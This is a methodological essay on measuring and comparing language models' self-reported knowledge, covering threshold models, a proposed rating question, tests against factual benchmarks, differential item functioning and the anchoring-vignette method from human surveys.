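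It doesn't follow that the small model was more sensitive to the wording. The larger models had only one error left to lose. In the threshold model, a model gives an invented name a knowledge category when its perceived level exceeds the threshold between NA and "limited". The distance between the average perceived level and that threshold is $\Phi^{-1}(0.975) = 1.96$ for llama-3-8b-instruct under Template 2 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.74) = 0.64$ under Template 3, a fall of 1.32. For the larger models, the same fall from $\Phi^{-1}(0.005) = -2.58$ would give

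$$\Phi(-2.58 - 1.32) \approx 0.00005$$

or about 0.01 errors in 200 names. Template 3 could therefore have had exactly the same effect on every model's threshold. This matters because an equal shift would leave comparisons between models intact, while an unequal one would change them.

The design also can't show which change, or combination of changes, caused the improvement. Template 3 replaces descriptions with counts, adds example species and is longer. It also refers to a "species", where Template 2 refers to a "strain", a particular lineage within a species. Template 2 includes an instruction to answer NA if the name is not a real strain, and a two-word species name never identifies a strain.

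To separate the effects of these choices, researchers could write eight prompts, one for every combination of counts or descriptions, examples or no examples, and "strain" or "species". Each model would answer all eight prompts for the same names. The experiment would need models with error rates well away from 0% and 100%, because rates near those limits have little room to change.

Offering NA does not guarantee that models will use it. Under Template 2, llama-3-8b-instruct gave almost every invented name a knowledge category instead of NA. When all 57 models rated the names with Template 3, about a third of their answers were errors.

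NA also needs a more careful definition. In Templates 2 and 3 it covers both names that are not real and species with too little information, and MicrobeLLM's notes add cases where the model is uncertain. Under the trait-specific prompts, a model should answer NA if it can't separate its knowledge of the trait from a general assumption about related bacteria. This is nearly the same as the prompts' definition of "limited", so two models that both guess from the genus could follow the instructions and still answer differently, one with NA and the other with "limited".

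A model can't reliably tell a real species it has never encountered from an invented one. Researchers should therefore ask the model whether it recognises the name, and check for themselves whether the subject exists.

### A model question

The following question tries to avoid these faults. No study has tested it.

> Imagine a test of 100 short-answer factual questions about {subject}, ranging from introductory to specialist. You answer from memory, without searching. How many would you expect to answer correctly?
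>
> - unrecognised: you do not recognise this subject
> - limited: 37 or fewer
> - moderate: 38 to 72
> - extensive: 73 or more
>
> Reply with one of these four words only.

The question asks about expected test results because researchers can measure those. The test should use short-answer questions, since a model can get a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. For a narrow subject, such as one species of bacterium, the test would have to use fewer questions, with the cut-offs expressed as percentages.

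Using three knowledge categories keeps the number of thresholds small, and repeated runs can recover some of the detail this loses. A researcher who needs finer distinctions could use five. The numerical ranges define the categories, and the familiar labels make them easier to read. The exact cut-offs are a matter of choice, but they lie between multiples of five because models tend to give round numbers, and a cut-off at 75 would fall on a common estimate. Researchers should run a pilot to check that models use all the categories.

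The question includes no example subjects, for the reasons above. "Unrecognised" replaces NA and can serve as the lowest category, since a model that doesn't recognise a subject would presumably report very little knowledge of it.

The question asks for one word because explanations may make models harder to compare. When Petridis and colleagues asked for a reason along with each number, individual models usually became more consistent but differed more from one another. In one run, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

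Researchers should also vary the order of the answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* did this for its scenario questions, to control for any preference for a position in the list. If a model replies with a word that isn't on the list, such as "high", asking again is safer than converting the answer to "extensive", as Münch and colleagues did, because converting it assumes that the model uses both words for the same level.

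### Could a good rubric make adjustment unnecessary?

If every model applied the numbers in the question as written, they would all have the same thresholds ($\tau_{i,k} = \tau_k$ for every model $i$). Anchoring vignettes would then have nothing to correct. Models could still misjudge how many questions they would get right, but vignettes don't correct this self-perception bias.

A rubric alone may not be enough. Template 3 contained explicit counts, yet gpt-4o-mini chose "extensive" more than twelve times as often as gpt-4. But the template's contradictions make it a poor test, and overestimation could also explain the gap.

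Dai and Wang's results are more worrying, because they suggest that models may keep some of their usual habits even when a prompt redefines the scale. In one experiment they raised the bottom of the confidence scale from 0 to 60, so that 60 now meant no confidence. A model that adapted fully would replace an answer of 80 with 92, which is also four fifths of the way up the scale. Instead, the models' answers clustered near the top of the new scale, and their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than before. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's answers fell clearly outside the range.

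One way to test the rubric is to ask each model, in a separate run, to predict its score as a number. A model that predicts 60 but describes its knowledge as "extensive" is not applying the rubric's thresholds. If all models changed category at about the same predicted scores, and those scores matched the rubric, that would be good evidence that they share thresholds. Any remaining gap between predicted and measured scores would be self-perception bias. The test assumes that a model makes the same judgement in both runs, which may not hold, since it could rate itself differently when answering in numbers than in words.

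To test whether the rubric itself makes ratings more comparable, researchers would have the same models rate the same subjects twice, once with bare labels and once with the numerical definitions. For each version, they would estimate the predicted score at which each model begins to answer "extensive". If the rubric works, these scores should vary less between models when the definitions are included. If the scores still vary widely with the definitions, better wording is not enough, and an adjustment is worth trying.

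## Testing self-reports against what models know

Asking a model to predict its score can show whether it applies a rubric, but the prediction is still a self-report. Researchers can check self-reports against the model's performance on factual questions with known answers. They should first test whether each model's self-reports follow its own knowledge at all, since adjusting thresholds won't help if the reports mostly reflect something else. They can then test whether models that know the same amount choose different categories.

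### Does a self-report follow the model's own knowledge?

*Strangers to Themselves* tested this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Nine models, three of them at two settings each, estimated how often they would answer correctly in each subject. The table shows how well predictors matched a model's actual accuracy across 23 subjects held back for the final test.

| Predictor of a model's accuracy by subject | Average correlation |
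|---|---|
| Its own estimate from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| Its own estimate after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| Its estimate for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy | 0.83 |

The estimates based on a description were almost useless. The question proposed in the previous section may have the same problem, because it also gives a model little more than a subject's name and asks for an expected score.

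Noise in the accuracy figures can't explain the result, because other models' accuracy predicted the same figures very well. That correlation also means the models mostly found the same subjects hard. The paper estimates that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so the test could barely have detected a model's awareness of its own particular strengths. But the models could have done well just by knowing which subjects are hard for language models in general, and their estimates didn't reflect that.

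Seeing the questions considerably improved the models' estimates about themselves. It improved their estimates about AI agents in general by about as much, so the gain probably came from judging how hard the questions were rather than from self-knowledge.

These correlations also don't measure whether a model overestimates or underestimates its accuracy overall. A model could rank its subjects perfectly and still overrate itself by 30 percentage points on every one. On average, the models underestimated their accuracy by 8 percentage points when judging from the description and overestimated it by 7 after seeing the questions. Comparing two models requires each model's own figure, because an average can hide errors in opposite directions.

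*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, which measures recognition with NameRank, found a near-zero correlation between models' rankings and their own records. The paper is more encouraging than this result suggests, because each record was a score for a single answer about a name and depended partly on how detailed the reference answer was. The paper doesn't treat these scores as a scale of how deeply a model knows one name compared with another.

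The same experiment included pairs in which a model knew one name and not the other. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the name they knew in 63% to 74% of these pairs and the unknown name in 9% to 14%. In most of the rest, they answered that they recognised neither. Even when the unknown name was the more famous one, they chose it at most 9% of the time, though each model had only 14 to 69 such pairs. These models seem fairly good at telling whether they recognise a subject, which supports including "unrecognised" as an answer, but it is much less clear that they can tell moderate from extensive knowledge.

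The bacteria study also found a usable signal: accuracy rose as self-rated knowledge went from "limited" to "extensive". Differences in fame may explain why the signal appeared there but not in the MMLU test. Some bacteria have thousands of articles and others a handful, so a model that reports only how well known a species is will usually be more accurate on the species it rates highly. MMLU's subjects, such as law and chemistry, are all well covered, and fame is a poor guide to which ones a model will do worse on.

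A signal based on fame can help to filter one model's output but not to compare models. Researchers should therefore check whether a model's self-reports follow its own scores after allowing for other models' average score on the same subjects. The partial correlation does this:

$$r_{RK \cdot F} = \frac{r_{RK} - r_{RF}\, r_{KF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RF}^2)(1 - r_{KF}^2)}}$$

Here $R$ is the self-report, $K$ the model's own score and $F$ the other models' average. Suppose a model's self-reports correlate 0.50 with its own scores and 0.60 with the others' average, and its own scores correlate 0.83 with that average, as in the MMLU test. The partial correlation is then about zero, so the self-reports contain no sign of anything the model knows that other models don't. If the self-reports correlated 0.60 with the model's own scores instead, the partial correlation would be 0.23.

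A partial correlation near zero isn't conclusive. An average over many models is less noisy than a single model's score, so controlling for it can remove some of the correlation that is due to the model's own knowledge.

Researchers should run this check for each model separately. *Strangers to Themselves* also measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, and some models rated themselves strongest in exactly the subjects where they gave in. This result concerns steadiness under pressure rather than knowledge. But if some models' self-reports of knowledge were also highest where they knew least, pooling those reports with other models' would hide both patterns.

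Models' self-reports of knowledge need to be checked against factual questions, because agreement with a second questionnaire doesn't show that they are accurate. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had developed for people. Scores on different questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts, but they did not match the models' behavior in related tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women. Some of the correlations between scores and behavior were negative.

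### Matching models on measured knowledge

If self-reports pass the first check, the next question is whether two models with equal knowledge give the same answers. The technical term for this is *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the answer, $\xi$ the respondent's hidden level, $g$ the respondent's group and $F$ the distribution of answers. If we know a respondent's level, we learn nothing more about the likely answer from knowing the group. For self-reports of knowledge, each model is its own group.

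Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. They do not measure how far any two models differ.

No published study appears to have tested models' self-reports of knowledge for invariance, so the procedure below is a proposal. It adapts the regression that testing specialists use to detect differential item functioning (DIF). In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues recently applied that regression to chatbots and students who took the same exams.

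The researcher needs perhaps 100 subjects, from familiar to obscure, each with its own factual questions. Every model rates the subjects and answers the questions in separate sessions, so that neither task affects the other. The researcher then compares the categories that models chose for subjects on which they scored equally. This works only if the models' scores overlap. If one model scores above 70% on every subject and another below 50%, they have no equal scores to compare. Zeinfeld and colleagues handled this problem by excluding students whose overall scores fell outside the chatbots' range.

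Sorting subjects into bands of equal scores wastes data, and an ordered probit can use all of them:

$$P(R_{is} \le k) = \Phi\left(\tau_k - \beta K_{is} - \gamma_i - \delta_i K_{is}\right)$$

$R_{is}$ is the category that model $i$ chooses for subject $s$, with limited as 1, moderate as 2 and extensive as 3. $K_{is}$ is its measured knowledge, in percentage points above or below some middling score such as 60%. One model serves as the reference, with $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set to zero. The other terms have these meanings:

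- $\beta$ is how strongly the reference model's answers follow its measured knowledge.
- $\gamma_i$ is how much higher or lower model $i$ answers than the reference model when both score 60%. If only this term differs from zero, the DIF is uniform.
- $\delta_i$ is the interaction between model and knowledge. If it differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and no single correction will remove it.

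The researcher first fits the equation with knowledge alone, then adds $\gamma_i$, then $\delta_i$, and checks how much each addition improves the fit. Zeinfeld and colleagues followed this sequence for right and wrong answers. They required a difference to be statistically significant and to improve the fit by a set minimum. The minimum is sensible because a large sample can make a trivial difference significant.

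Subjects with equal scores can still differ in fame. A strong model may score 60% on an obscure subject, while a weak one scores 60% on a famous subject. If both models' self-reports depend partly on fame, the weak model will answer "extensive" more often, and the regression will indicate a difference in thresholds that may not exist. Adding other models' average score on each subject to the regression should reduce this problem.

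### A worked example

Suppose that models A and B each have 100 subjects on which they scored about 60%. The percentages below are invented.

| Model | Limited | Moderate | Extensive | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10% | −0.25 | 1.28 |
| B | 10% | 35% | 55% | −1.28 | −0.13 |

The thresholds follow directly from the percentages. They are in units of the standard deviation of the random error, and zero is the average perceived level at a score of 60%, which the calculation assumes is the same for both models. The difference between the upper thresholds is

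$$\Phi^{-1}(0.55) - \Phi^{-1}(0.10) = 0.13 - (-1.28) = 1.41$$

The lower thresholds differ by 1.03. A single $\gamma$ would move both thresholds by the same amount, somewhere between 1.03 and 1.41, so it would not show that A's "moderate" covers a wider range than B's. Estimating each threshold separately, as in the table, avoids this.

The 95% confidence interval for the upper gap runs from about 1.0 to 1.8 with 100 subjects per model, and would run from about 0.5 to 2.3 with 20. These intervals account only for the limited number of subjects, not for errors in the knowledge scores.

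Error units are hard to interpret, so the researcher can divide by $\beta$ to convert them into test scores. If each extra percentage point of measured knowledge raises the perceived level by 0.07 units, a gap of 1.41 equals about 20 points. A would have to score about 80% to be as likely to answer "extensive" as B is at 60%.

With an interaction, the gap between the models would change with their score. Suppose that A answers "extensive" for 2% of the subjects on which it scores 40%, and B for 50%, while at a score of 80% both do so for 60%. The gap shrinks from about 2 error units to zero. B's answers hardly depend on what it knows, so moving its thresholds would not make them informative.

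The figure of 1.41 is a difference in thresholds only if A and B have the same self-perception bias. What the test really measures is a sum:

$$(\tau_{A,2} - \tau_{B,2}) + (b_B - b_A) = 1.41$$

Any combination of a lower threshold and overestimation that adds up to 1.41 fits the data equally well, no matter how many subjects or questions the researcher adds.

The sum is all a researcher needs to predict scores from self-reports, since it doesn't matter for that purpose why B answers "extensive" 20 points too early. But where factual questions exist, the scores themselves are better than any prediction. The correction would be most useful for subjects without a test, but using it there assumes that the gap stays the same, which is doubtful if a model's bias depends on how famous the subject is.

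### Errors in the knowledge test

Matching works only if equal scores mean equal knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* used 20 questions per subject. If a model would get 60% right in the long run, its score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 on 100 questions.

This error doesn't simply blur the comparison. It also makes the more knowledgeable model look as if it had lower thresholds. A model's best estimated knowledge of a subject lies between its score there and its average over all subjects:

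$$\text{estimated knowledge} = \rho K + (1 - \rho)\bar{K}$$

where $K$ is now the plain percentage score, $\bar{K}$ is the model's average score and $\rho$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in knowledge. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.5, and that A averages 50% and B averages 70%. On a subject where both score 60%, A's estimated knowledge is 55% and B's is 65%.

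The supposedly matched models differ by 10 points in knowledge. At 0.07 error units per point, this would produce a gap of 0.7 units, half the gap in the example, even if the thresholds were identical. With 100 questions instead of 20, reliability would rise from 0.5 to about 0.83 and the difference in knowledge would fall to about 3 points. *Strangers to Themselves* drops any combination of model and benchmark with a reliability below 0.5. That is a reasonable minimum for a correlation, but the example suggests that matching requires considerably higher reliability.

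A developer may also have trained a model on the test questions. The model's score will then overstate its knowledge, and accurate self-reports will look too low. Zeinfeld and colleagues mention this possibility for the newer chatbots in their study.

Individual questions can favour one model over another for other reasons, which is DIF in its original sense. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* suggests how common this could be. It tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on translated versions of two benchmarks. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 48.3% of school mathematics questions and 31.8% of MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. For Swahili, the MMLU figure was 69%.

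Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points among the questions with significant DIF. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random error inflates them somewhat. Direction matters for matching, however. If 30 questions out of 100 each favoured model B by 38 points, B's score would be about 11 points too high, and its thresholds would look about 0.8 error units higher than they are. If half of those 30 questions favoured A instead, the errors would cancel.

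Zeinfeld and colleagues found effects of similar size between people and chatbots. Their regression flagged 10 of the 40 questions in a university entrance exam and 10 of the 22 in a chemistry test. On one flagged chemistry question, the chatbots were right 92% of the time and the students 43%. On another, 37% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 78% of the students'. Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots did relatively well on questions that required applying formal rules, and badly on those that depended on diagrams, implied meanings or long calculations.

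A simpler method, which groups respondents into bands by score, flagged 29 and 17 questions. For all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the paper reports opposite directions for which group had the advantage. This is probably a labelling error. Only the regression's directions match the raw success rates in chemistry.

Neither study compares different families of language models, so the size of such effects between, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is unknown. A researcher can still screen the knowledge test by running the usual DIF regression on each question and removing those that clearly favour one model. Repeating the match with a different set of questions also helps, because a gap in self-reports that appears with only one set probably comes from the questions.

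Screening identifies questions that behave differently from the rest of the test, so it will not detect the bias if every question favours the same model.

### Related models and repeated runs

The number of models a study needs depends on its claim. Two models and many subjects are enough to show that B answers "extensive" more readily than A. A claim that small models in general have low thresholds requires many small models that are reasonably independent of one another.

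There are fewer independent models than releases. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them based on very few pretrained ones. A dozen versions of one base model may use the rating scale in similar ways, and counting them as 12 separate pieces of evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a language model as one respondent or as a population of respondents.

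Repeated runs create the same problem within a single model. Zeinfeld and colleagues ran six chatbots 20 times each and counted the results as 120 respondents. The effective number of respondents is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)r}$$

where $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ the number of runs per model and $r$ the correlation between runs of the same model. If $r$ were 0.8, the 120 runs would be worth about seven independent respondents.

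To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times and repeated the analysis, which should then have found nothing. The regression flagged no questions in the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the repetitions. All three distinguished poorly between strong and weak students, and the researchers recommend excluding such questions. But the samples consisted of independent people, so they couldn't reproduce the similarity between 20 runs of one chatbot. The check therefore provides little evidence about false alarms caused by that similarity.

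For each subject on which models A and B scored equally, a researcher could randomly decide whether to swap the labels on their self-reports, keeping all runs of a subject together. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a gap between the two models' self-reports arises by chance. If fewer than 50 of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance probably doesn't explain the real gap.

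The percentages in the worked example describe how A's answers vary across subjects with equal scores. Percentages from repeated runs on one subject describe only the randomness in generating text, which may be much smaller than the variation across subjects. A gap measured relative to one kind of variation therefore isn't comparable with a gap measured relative to the other.

### Comparing models with people

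Survey researchers have estimated thresholds for people on many scales, but a study of digital skills suggests that these thresholds would be badly wrong for models. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) took 14 questions from a South Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated their ability to use computers and mobile devices in four categories. They had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, answer as 1,300 fictional people with a matching mix of age, education, region and sex.

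The real respondents chose the lowest category in 21.5% of their answers about computers and 13.7% of those about mobile devices, while the model chose it in 0.2% and 0.3%. Among people aged 60 and over with at most a primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every computer question, and none of the fictional people in that group did. Song and Hong tried changing the instructions, reversing the order of the categories and describing each person's access to and use of technology, but none of these changes brought the low ratings up to human levels.

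The model was describing invented people, not itself, and other models might behave differently. The result is also ambiguous in the same way as the worked example, because the model may avoid the lowest category or may overestimate how well older people use computers. Either way, someone who applied human thresholds to its answers would conclude that almost nobody in South Korea lacks basic computer skills.

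The study also shows how one model's answers could distort the design of a scale. The model gave so few answers in the lowest category that a researcher with only its data would probably have merged that category with the one above. The same merger in the human data would have left 25.8% of people at the bottom of the computer scale, with no way to tell them apart. Researchers run a similar risk if they pilot a self-report scale for language models on a single model. If that model never answers "limited", its data can't be used to estimate the lower threshold, but the scale may need that category for other models.

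## How anchoring vignettes adjust answers in human surveys

Many survey answers can't be checked against a factual test, so King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes for these cases. Every respondent rates the same fictional people, so a systematic difference between two respondents' ratings suggests that they use different thresholds.

### Political influence in China and Mexico

In June 2002, a survey for the World Health Organization (WHO) asked 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 people in three provinces of Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. They could answer no say at all, little say, some say, a lot of say or unlimited say.

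Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers widely judged free and fair. Nothing similar had happened in China, yet Chinese respondents reported having more say in government. King and colleagues first analysed the answers with an ordinary ordered probit, which applies the same thresholds to everyone. After adjusting for age, sex and education, it placed the Chinese respondents 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans (standard error 0.08).

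The respondents also rated five fictional people, all of whom lack clean drinking water. King and colleagues ordered them from the most say to the least:

- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to act and will probably win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane thinks it futile to vote for the opposition party that has promised to help, because the government is certain to win.
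- Toshiro's local leaders could act, but they put industrial development first.
- Moses can't vote, believes that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

The adjustment reversed the result, placing Chinese respondents 0.36 standard deviations below Mexican respondents, with a standard error of 0.09. Chinese respondents had lower thresholds, so they often chose a higher category for the same amount of influence. About 40% of them rated their own say below Moses's.

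The adjusted ranking is more plausible, but King and colleagues had no independent measure of political influence to compare it with. The 40% figure may also reflect some respondents judging themselves more harshly than they judged Moses, which would violate response consistency. In a separate comparison of eyesight in Slovakia and China, which used an eye chart as an outside check, the adjustment recovered a difference that the ordinary ordered probit had missed.

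### Where the method came from

Survey researchers had long looked for common reference points. On the "self-anchoring scale" of the 1960s, respondents named the most extreme examples they could think of, such as their most liberal and most conservative friends, and placed themselves between them. The reference points still differed between respondents, because people know different examples.

In 1977 the political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey used election candidates instead of invented people. A candidate's position is the same for all voters, so differences in where voters place the candidate reveal how they use the scale. But real candidates may try to appear different to different voters. With invented people, researchers can decide exactly what respondents learn about them.

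Social scientists have used vignettes since the 1950s, but often to study how random changes in the details affected people's judgments (Salomon and Tandon, 2004, *Comparability of self rated health*). An anchoring vignette instead has to describe the same level to everyone. The WHO used them in health surveys in 61 countries in 2000 and 2001, and then in its World Health Survey, which covered about 80 countries. Researchers still use the method, as in *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* (2026).

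Experience with these surveys also changed the advice on how to ask the questions. *Global patterns of healthy life expectancy in the year 2002* excluded a postal survey of the United States because it had presented the vignettes in order of severity. A guide for survey designers, *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), explains that respondents who see them in that order may simply put one vignette in each category. It recommends putting the vignettes in random order and asking for the self-report first, so that the vignettes don't influence it. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* later argued, based on telephone and online experiments, that this influence can be useful because vignettes can help communicate what the question means.

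King and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler method of asking people which fictional person they most resemble, but found that it worked less well, partly because respondents had trouble keeping all the vignettes in mind. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* also reports experiments in which a single direct comparison produced inconsistent and less informative answers.

### The two assumptions

*Response consistency* means that a person uses the same thresholds for the self-report and the vignettes. It has to hold only within one person's answers to one question, so thresholds may differ between people and between questions. But a person who requires a great deal of influence before answering "a lot of say" must apply the same standard when rating Alison.

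*Vignette equivalence* requires all respondents to perceive the same level in a vignette, on the same single scale, apart from random error. King and colleagues found a clear violation while preparing questions about health, for which they had considered describing someone who could run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

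*Anchoring Vignettes* explains the effect of imperfect response consistency with simple arithmetic. Let $A$ be the respondent's actual level, $D_s$ the distortion that thresholds cause in the self-report, and $D_v$ the distortion they cause in the vignette ratings. Subtracting one distortion from the other gives

$$(A + D_s) - D_v = A + (D_s - D_v)$$

If the two distortions are equal, only $A$ remains. If $D_s$ is 0.8 and $D_v$ is 0.5, the adjustment reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.3. But if $D_v$ is $-0.2$, the adjustment increases the error to 1.0. According to the guide, the two distortions should be similar because they come from the same person. This is plausible but needs testing. Any self-perception bias would also remain after the subtraction.

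### The rank method

The simpler of King and colleagues' two methods needs no statistical model. It replaces each respondent's answer with the place that the answer occupies among the same respondent's vignette ratings. Let $y_i$ be respondent $i$'s self-report and $z_{i1}, \ldots, z_{iJ}$ the ratings of $J$ vignettes, ordered from the lowest level to the highest. The place $C_i$ is

$$C_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i < z_{i1} \\ 2 & \text{if } y_i = z_{i1} \\ 3 & \text{if } z_{i1} < y_i < z_{i2} \\ \;\vdots & \\ 2J+1 & \text{if } y_i > z_{iJ} \end{cases}$$

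A self-rating can take one of $J$ positions level with a vignette or one of $J+1$ positions below, between or above the vignettes. With Moses, Jane and Alison as the only vignettes, there are seven positions. The ratings below are invented.

| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self-report | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no say | a lot | unlimited | some | 3 |
| Bo | no say | little | a lot | some | 5 |
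| Carla | no say | unlimited | unlimited | a lot | 3 |

Ana and Bo both answer "some say", but Ana puts herself below Jane and Bo puts himself above her. Jane's influence is the same in both surveys, so if the assumptions hold, Bo must have more influence than Ana. Carla reports more say than Bo but ends up ranked below him, the same kind of reversal that happened with China and Mexico.

The places are still only ordered categories, and the number of answer options limits how finely they can separate people. Five vignettes give 11 places. But if a respondent uses each category of a five-category scale for a different vignette, the self-report must equal one of the vignette ratings, so six of those places are impossible.

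### Ties and misordered vignettes

Respondents often give two vignettes the same rating, or rate them in the reverse of the order the researchers intended. A self-report may then fit more than one line of the definition. When it does, its place is the range from the lowest to the highest of those lines.

*anchors*, Wand, King and Lau's article on their software for the method, lists all 13 possible patterns for two vignettes and a self-report. Nine of the patterns, including some with ties or misorderings, give a single place, and the other four give a range. In the examples here, Moses is the lower vignette and Alison the higher one. A respondent who rates Moses and Alison equally, and herself below both, is in place 1.

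| Moses | Alison | Self-report | What is true | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some | some | some | Equal to Moses (2) and to Alison (4) | 2 to 4 |
| a lot | some | some | Below Moses (1), equal to Alison (4) | 1 to 4 |
| some | little | some | Equal to Moses (2), above Alison (5) | 2 to 5 |
| a lot | little | some | Below Moses (1), above Alison (5) | 1 to 5 |

In the last row, the respondent thinks Moses has more say than Alison and puts herself between them. Her answers don't exclude any of the five places.

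To count the people in each place, researchers must decide how to handle respondents who have a range of places instead of a single one. Leaving them out may bias the result if people with ties differ from the rest. King and colleagues divided each of these respondents equally among the places in their range, a method King (2007) later called "wrong, but simple" in *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*.

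King and Wand (2006), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed better ways to analyse such data. One uses a version of ordered probit that accepts ranges as well as single places. For a respondent with traits $x$ and a range from $m$ to $n$, the probability of place $j$ is

$$P(C = j \mid m \le C \le n, x) = \frac{P(C = j \mid x)}{\sum_{l=m}^{n} P(C = l \mid x)}$$

Suppose 10% of people with the respondent's traits are in place 2, 5% in place 3 and 25% in place 4. A range from 2 to 4 then becomes a 25% chance of place 2, 12.5% of place 3 and 62.5% of place 4.

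The choice of how to assign ranges to places can matter a good deal. Wand and colleagues analyse data from 3,500 people who rated their own freedom to criticise the government and that of fictional people. With four vignettes, 1,013 respondents had a range instead of a single place. The estimated share of respondents in place 7 of 9 was 16.1% with equal division, 17.5% with the probit, and 31.0% when the researchers assigned the ranges to concentrate respondents in as few places as possible.

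### The ordered probit version

The rank method treats a misordering as a loss of information, although it may be only random error. It also requires every respondent to rate the vignettes. King and colleagues therefore developed a statistical model called CHOPIT (*compound hierarchical ordered probit*). One part models self-reports, the other models vignette ratings, and both use the same thresholds.

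For a single self-report question, CHOPIT uses the threshold model described earlier, without self-perception bias. The respondent's level now depends on traits $X_i$, such as country, age and education:

$$\mu_i = X_i\beta$$

For vignette $j$, the fictional person's level is $\theta_j$, and respondent $i$ perceives it with random error:

$$Z^*_{ij} = \theta_j + u_{ij}, \qquad u_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

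The same thresholds turn both perceived levels, $Y^*_i$ and $Z^*_{ij}$, into answers. They depend on traits $V_i$, which may be the same traits as in $X_i$:

$$\tau_{i,1} = \gamma_1 V_i, \qquad \tau_{i,k} = \tau_{i,k-1} + e^{\gamma_k V_i} \quad (k \ge 2)$$

The exponential is always positive, so each threshold is higher than the one before it. $\theta_j$ has no subscript $i$ because the model assumes vignette equivalence, and the same $\gamma$ applies to self-reports and vignettes because the model assumes response consistency. When a survey has several self-report questions about the same thing, $\mu_i$ also includes a random term for differences between people that their recorded traits don't explain.

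King and colleagues' estimates for China and Mexico show how the model works. The following figures come from applying their coefficients to a 40-year-old man with 10 years of education in each country.

| | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|
| Level of political say, $\mu$ | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Threshold between no say and little | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| Threshold between little and some | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| Threshold between some and a lot | 1.87 | 0.97 |
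| Threshold between a lot and unlimited | 2.12 | 1.45 |
| Chance of answering "no say at all" | 47% | 22% |

The man in China has less say, but his thresholds are lower by even more, so he is less likely to answer "no say at all". With the Mexican thresholds, he would have a 61% chance of giving that answer. The gap between the countries is about 1.2 at the second threshold but 0.7 at the fourth, so subtracting a constant from the Chinese answers would not have corrected them.

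The vignettes' estimated levels range from 0.62 for Moses to 1.28 for Alison, in the order King and colleagues intended. They are surprisingly close together, given that Alison's candidate is about to win and Moses can't vote.

### Why the model needs vignettes

The chance of answering "no say at all" is $\Phi(\tau_{i,1} - \mu_i)$. The threshold is 1.06 lower in China than in Mexico and the level is 0.36 lower, so the difference between them is 0.70 lower. From the self-reports alone, we can estimate only the 0.70. The same answers would fit equally well if the two countries had the same threshold and the Chinese had 0.70 more say, which is close to the misleading result from the ordinary ordered probit.

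For a vignette, the corresponding chance is $\Phi((\tau_{i,1} - \theta_j)/\sigma)$. Since $\theta_j$ is the same in both countries, any difference in this chance between them must come from the threshold. The model estimates both parts together, using the vignettes to determine the thresholds, which it then uses to interpret the self-reports.

Even then, the data determine only relative positions. Adding 5 to every level and threshold, or doubling every level, threshold and standard deviation, would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale by leaving the constant term out of $X_i\beta$ and setting the variance of $\varepsilon_i$ to 1. Wand and colleagues also describe an alternative that sets the lowest vignette to 0 and the highest to 1. On that scale, the man in Mexico would be at about 0.07, just above Moses, and the man in China would be at about −0.48.

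King and colleagues tested the estimation on 1,000 simulated data sets in which people in one country had higher levels and correspondingly higher thresholds. Ordinary ordered probit found no difference between the countries, while CHOPIT recovered the true difference. The simulated people followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the result doesn't show that real people do.

CHOPIT can also work when only some respondents rate the vignettes, because it predicts thresholds from respondents' traits. If the vignettes show that older people have higher thresholds, the model also assumes higher thresholds for older people who never saw a vignette. A survey could give each of four vignettes to a quarter of its respondents, which would take about as much time as asking everybody one extra question.

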